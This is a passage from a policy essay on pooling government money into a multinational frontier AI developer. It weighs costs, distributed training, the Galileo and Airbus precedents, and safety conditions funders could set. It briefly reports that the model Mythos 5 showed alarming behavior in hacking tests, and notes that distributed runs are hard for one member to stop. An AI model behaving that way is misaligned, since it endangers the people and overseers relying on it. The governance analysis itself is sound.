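The estimate is rough, as Leicht says. He allows $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year, but four years of those salaries come to at most $4.8 billion. Correcting the salary figure would hardly change the total, because more than half of the money goes to chips and data centers.

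Leicht budgets $80 billion to keep voters and host regions happy but nothing specifically for safety testing or safeguards, though some of the 3,000 technical staff could work on safety. Spending 5 percent of the project's budget on safety would come to $25 billion, as much as he would spend on buying other companies' teams and technology.

Governments would own the resulting company and could later sell shares in it. Its leaders would run it like a private company, and each member would appoint a senior official, or "czar", to deal with it. Leicht expects the United States to press members to leave and perhaps to block chip exports. In response, the coalition would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials. But he concludes that "none of this will happen", because cautious treasuries won't borrow so much for a speculative project.

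In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful and think a partnership could come close to the frontier without matching American spending. They project that one leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. Leicht's figure is far higher mainly because he counts the processors needed for experiments, coding agents and several generations of models.

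Abecassis and colleagues also think a partnership could recruit enough talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This count includes people who left those countries long ago, so it is weak evidence of how many would return.

European countries have already agreed to set up a smaller pooled project, the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture that should start work in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). Its initial funding is just over €1 billion ($1.2 billion), less than half the projected cost of one leading training run in 2027. Unless its funding grows enormously, the lab will probably lag behind the frontier.

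Whether that is worthwhile is disputed. Leicht thinks a follower would be worth paying for only if the United States hid its best models, since countries could otherwise buy them, but a follower can't copy models that are hidden. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* instead recommends a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the market competitive. Moonshot matched Mythos 5 on several hacking tests, which supports this view. But Moonshot was able to learn from leading models that were on sale, and Leicht expects this to become harder.

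### Training in several countries at once

Until recently, a pooled developer would have had to put most of its chips in one place. During ordinary training, chips share results after almost every step, and links between distant data centers are too slow for this. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed training" for runs that one organization coordinates across distant sites.

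In its simplest form, every site starts with the same weights, θ. Site k trains its copy for H steps on its own data and ends with θₖ. The sites then update the shared weights by the average change:

new θ = θ + average of (θₖ − θ).

They exchange data once every H steps instead of after each one. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, and a step takes ten seconds. A site would need a link of 112 gigabits per second to send its full weights after every step, but only about 1.1 gigabits per second to send them every 100 steps.

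Google DeepMind has used a more advanced version to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that models trained this way scored 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for ordinary training. Frontier models are far larger, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that developers haven't yet shown the newest techniques work at that scale.

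The results volunteers and startups have achieved with decentralized training are a poor guide to what governments could do. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest models trained by groups pooling computers over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier models. Governments could instead link large data centers with dedicated cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible training run that connects 23 sites along 4,800 kilometers of fiber and draws 10 gigawatts, nearly twice the power Leicht's project would need.

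*Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND paper by Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), concludes that distributed training would ease two of Europe's problems. Power companies can supply several medium-sized sites more easily than one enormous one, and more countries would get a share of the jobs and investment. But distributed training doesn't add chips, and at the start of 2026 Europe had the equivalent of about 123,000 Nvidia H100 processors, compared with 1.4 million in the United States. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect Europe to have about 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million. Leicht's project needs 3 million newer chips, each roughly twice as fast as an H100, so it would need about twice Europe's entire planned capacity.

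Training in several countries also makes a model harder to control. In the simple method, every site holds a full copy of the weights, so ten sites mean ten copies to protect. Douillard reports that training continued even after losing whole sites. This helps when hardware fails, but it also means a member worried about safety couldn't stop a run by switching off its own data center.

### What happened with Galileo and Airbus

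Abecassis and colleagues name Airbus as a precedent for a shared AI developer. The satellite navigation system Galileo is a closer match because Europe built it to avoid depending on a service that another government could switch off. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny it in a crisis after that. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make even allies build alternatives.

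European countries built one satellite navigation system together, Galileo. Russia and China have their own global systems, and India and Japan built regional ones, so fear of dependence doesn't always lead countries to pool their money. Europe already had shared institutions that could pay for Galileo, and it had a strong reason to cooperate because a third of a constellation can't provide a reliable service. Governments have less need to pool their money for AI, since a third of the budget still buys a working model.

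Galileo was late and expensive. The EU had expected private companies to pay two-thirds of the cost of deploying it, but negotiations collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers took over. In 2009 the European Court of Auditors reported that the development phase was five years behind schedule and that its estimated cost had risen from €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion. It partly blamed member states for delaying decisions in order to help their own industries. Galileo began offering services in December 2016, eight years later than first planned. It failed for about six days in July 2019, but billions of phones now use it.

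Britain helped build the Galileo satellite navigation system but lost its role in the system's encrypted government service when it left the EU. It studied building its own system and abandoned the idea in 2020. A country that helps pay for a shared AI developer could also end up outside the partnership, so members need to agree in advance what would happen to that country's access and its copy of the weights.

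Airbus began in 1970, when several national aircraft makers in Europe were having trouble selling enough planes. National projects continued for a time alongside this pooled effort. France's Dassault developed the Mercure, which only one airline bought, and West Germany's VFW developed the VFW 614 jet but built only 19. Airbus struggled to sell its first model for years, but by 2003 it was delivering more airliners than Boeing.

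Airbus still had trouble working across borders after it became successful. German and French teams designing the A380 used incompatible versions of the same software, so wiring made in Hamburg did not fit when workers installed it in Toulouse. The plane was about two years late, and in 2006 Airbus's parent company expected the delays to cost €4.8 billion in profits by 2010. Government support also led to a long trade dispute, in which the United States won the right to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year.

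Regulators had to certify that each Airbus design was safe. To sell to American airlines, Airbus also needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator in its main competitor's home country. A pooled AI developer would face no comparable check unless its members created one.

### The safety case for pooling

A shared developer can avoid repeating the same safety work. If ten national laboratories each need a 20-week evaluation, testers must do 200 weeks of work, compared with 20 for one shared model. The safety-budget formula also gives a better result with fewer developers, although a frontier model needs much more demanding tests than a weak national one.

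Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, AI governance researchers at Uppsala University, see influence over training as the main advantage of a partnership over buying access. A country that buys access can't decide whether a developer rewards honesty, how it responds to bad behavior during training, or how fast it moves. They point to Mythos 5, which showed alarming behavior in British hacking tests soon after Europe had struggled to get access to it. Members of a partnership could make these decisions together, but the researchers say this "does not make a partnership safety-leaning by default".

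Leicht's version of a partnership could have the opposite effect. He would copy the structure of today's leading companies, hire their staff and race to catch up. His czars would tell the developer about governments' limits, but they would also tell governments when government actions were slowing the developer down. Officials with both jobs can't replace an independent inspector. Members would also own the company, so they would lose money if its model failed a safety test.

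A pooled developer could also make the leading companies less careful. In the race model, a pooled developer that took second place and halved the leader's lead could halve the leader's caution, while twenty weak national developers would have no such effect.

But the newcomer might be friendlier than the team it displaced. If enmity also fell by half, the leader could be as cautious as before. European governments would probably rather see an American company build a safe system than risk a disaster to get there first. They would be funding the project because they distrust the United States, though, so counting on low enmity would be unwise.

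Even when a program has only one developer, its members may each decide separately whether to release a model. Suppose ten members each hold a copy of a dangerous model, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of publishing it or letting someone steal it. The chance that at least one copy gets out is about 18 percent, the same as for ten separate developers with the same odds. Keeping the weights in one or two places would reduce this risk, but members would then have less protection if the host country cut them off.

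Abecassis and colleagues leave the founding members to decide whether to license their models, host them centrally or publish them. They also expect that having members with different interests would make the technology harder to withhold. That would help countries that need access, but it could be dangerous if a model helped people build weapons.

### What funders could require

Governments can attach safety conditions to any of these designs because they fund the projects. The simplest condition is a minimum safety budget, but a flat percentage works badly when projects differ so much in size. Five percent would give Leicht's project billions of dollars, but it would leave the smallest national projects with too little to hire an expert for a month. A funder could instead list the tests and safeguards that a model of a given ability needs, and pay for a shared testing service that small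 developers can use.

The floor should cover computing power as well as money, since safety teams need processors that a developer may prefer to use for training. A 5 percent floor would reserve 500 of South Korea's planned 10,000 processors. The funder could also keep the safety money in a separate account so that a late project couldn't spend it on something else.

Testing before release needs a deadline that the developer can't ignore, so a government could hold back a fifth of its grant until outside testers had examined the finished model, including a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. Even a full evaluation might take only two weeks, a short delay in a project that lasts years. A separate agency should decide when to make the final payment, because the ministry that funded the model will want to launch it. A developer owned by several countries should use at least one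 tester from a country that isn't an owner, just as Airbus needed American approval.

Governments that don't build models can still set conditions on the ones they use. A government that buys access to a model could ask for the supplier's test results and the right to test the model in the country's own languages before public offices use it. A small country may have too little bargaining power to get this alone, which is a reason to negotiate jointly with other countries. A government that runs open-weight models could refuse to pay for any adapted version that nobody has retested. South Korea could have set aside some points for safety in its national contest.

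Funders should settle the release policy before training starts, when no one is yet tempted to show off an impressive model. The policy could allow a developer to publish weights only if outside testers found that the model added no serious danger beyond that of models people could already download. This rule alone would let developers publish ever more dangerous models as their competitors did, so the policy also needs fixed limits, for example on how much a model can help someone make biological weapons. In a pooled project, the policy should stop any member from publishing the weights on its own and require a member that leaves to delete its copy.
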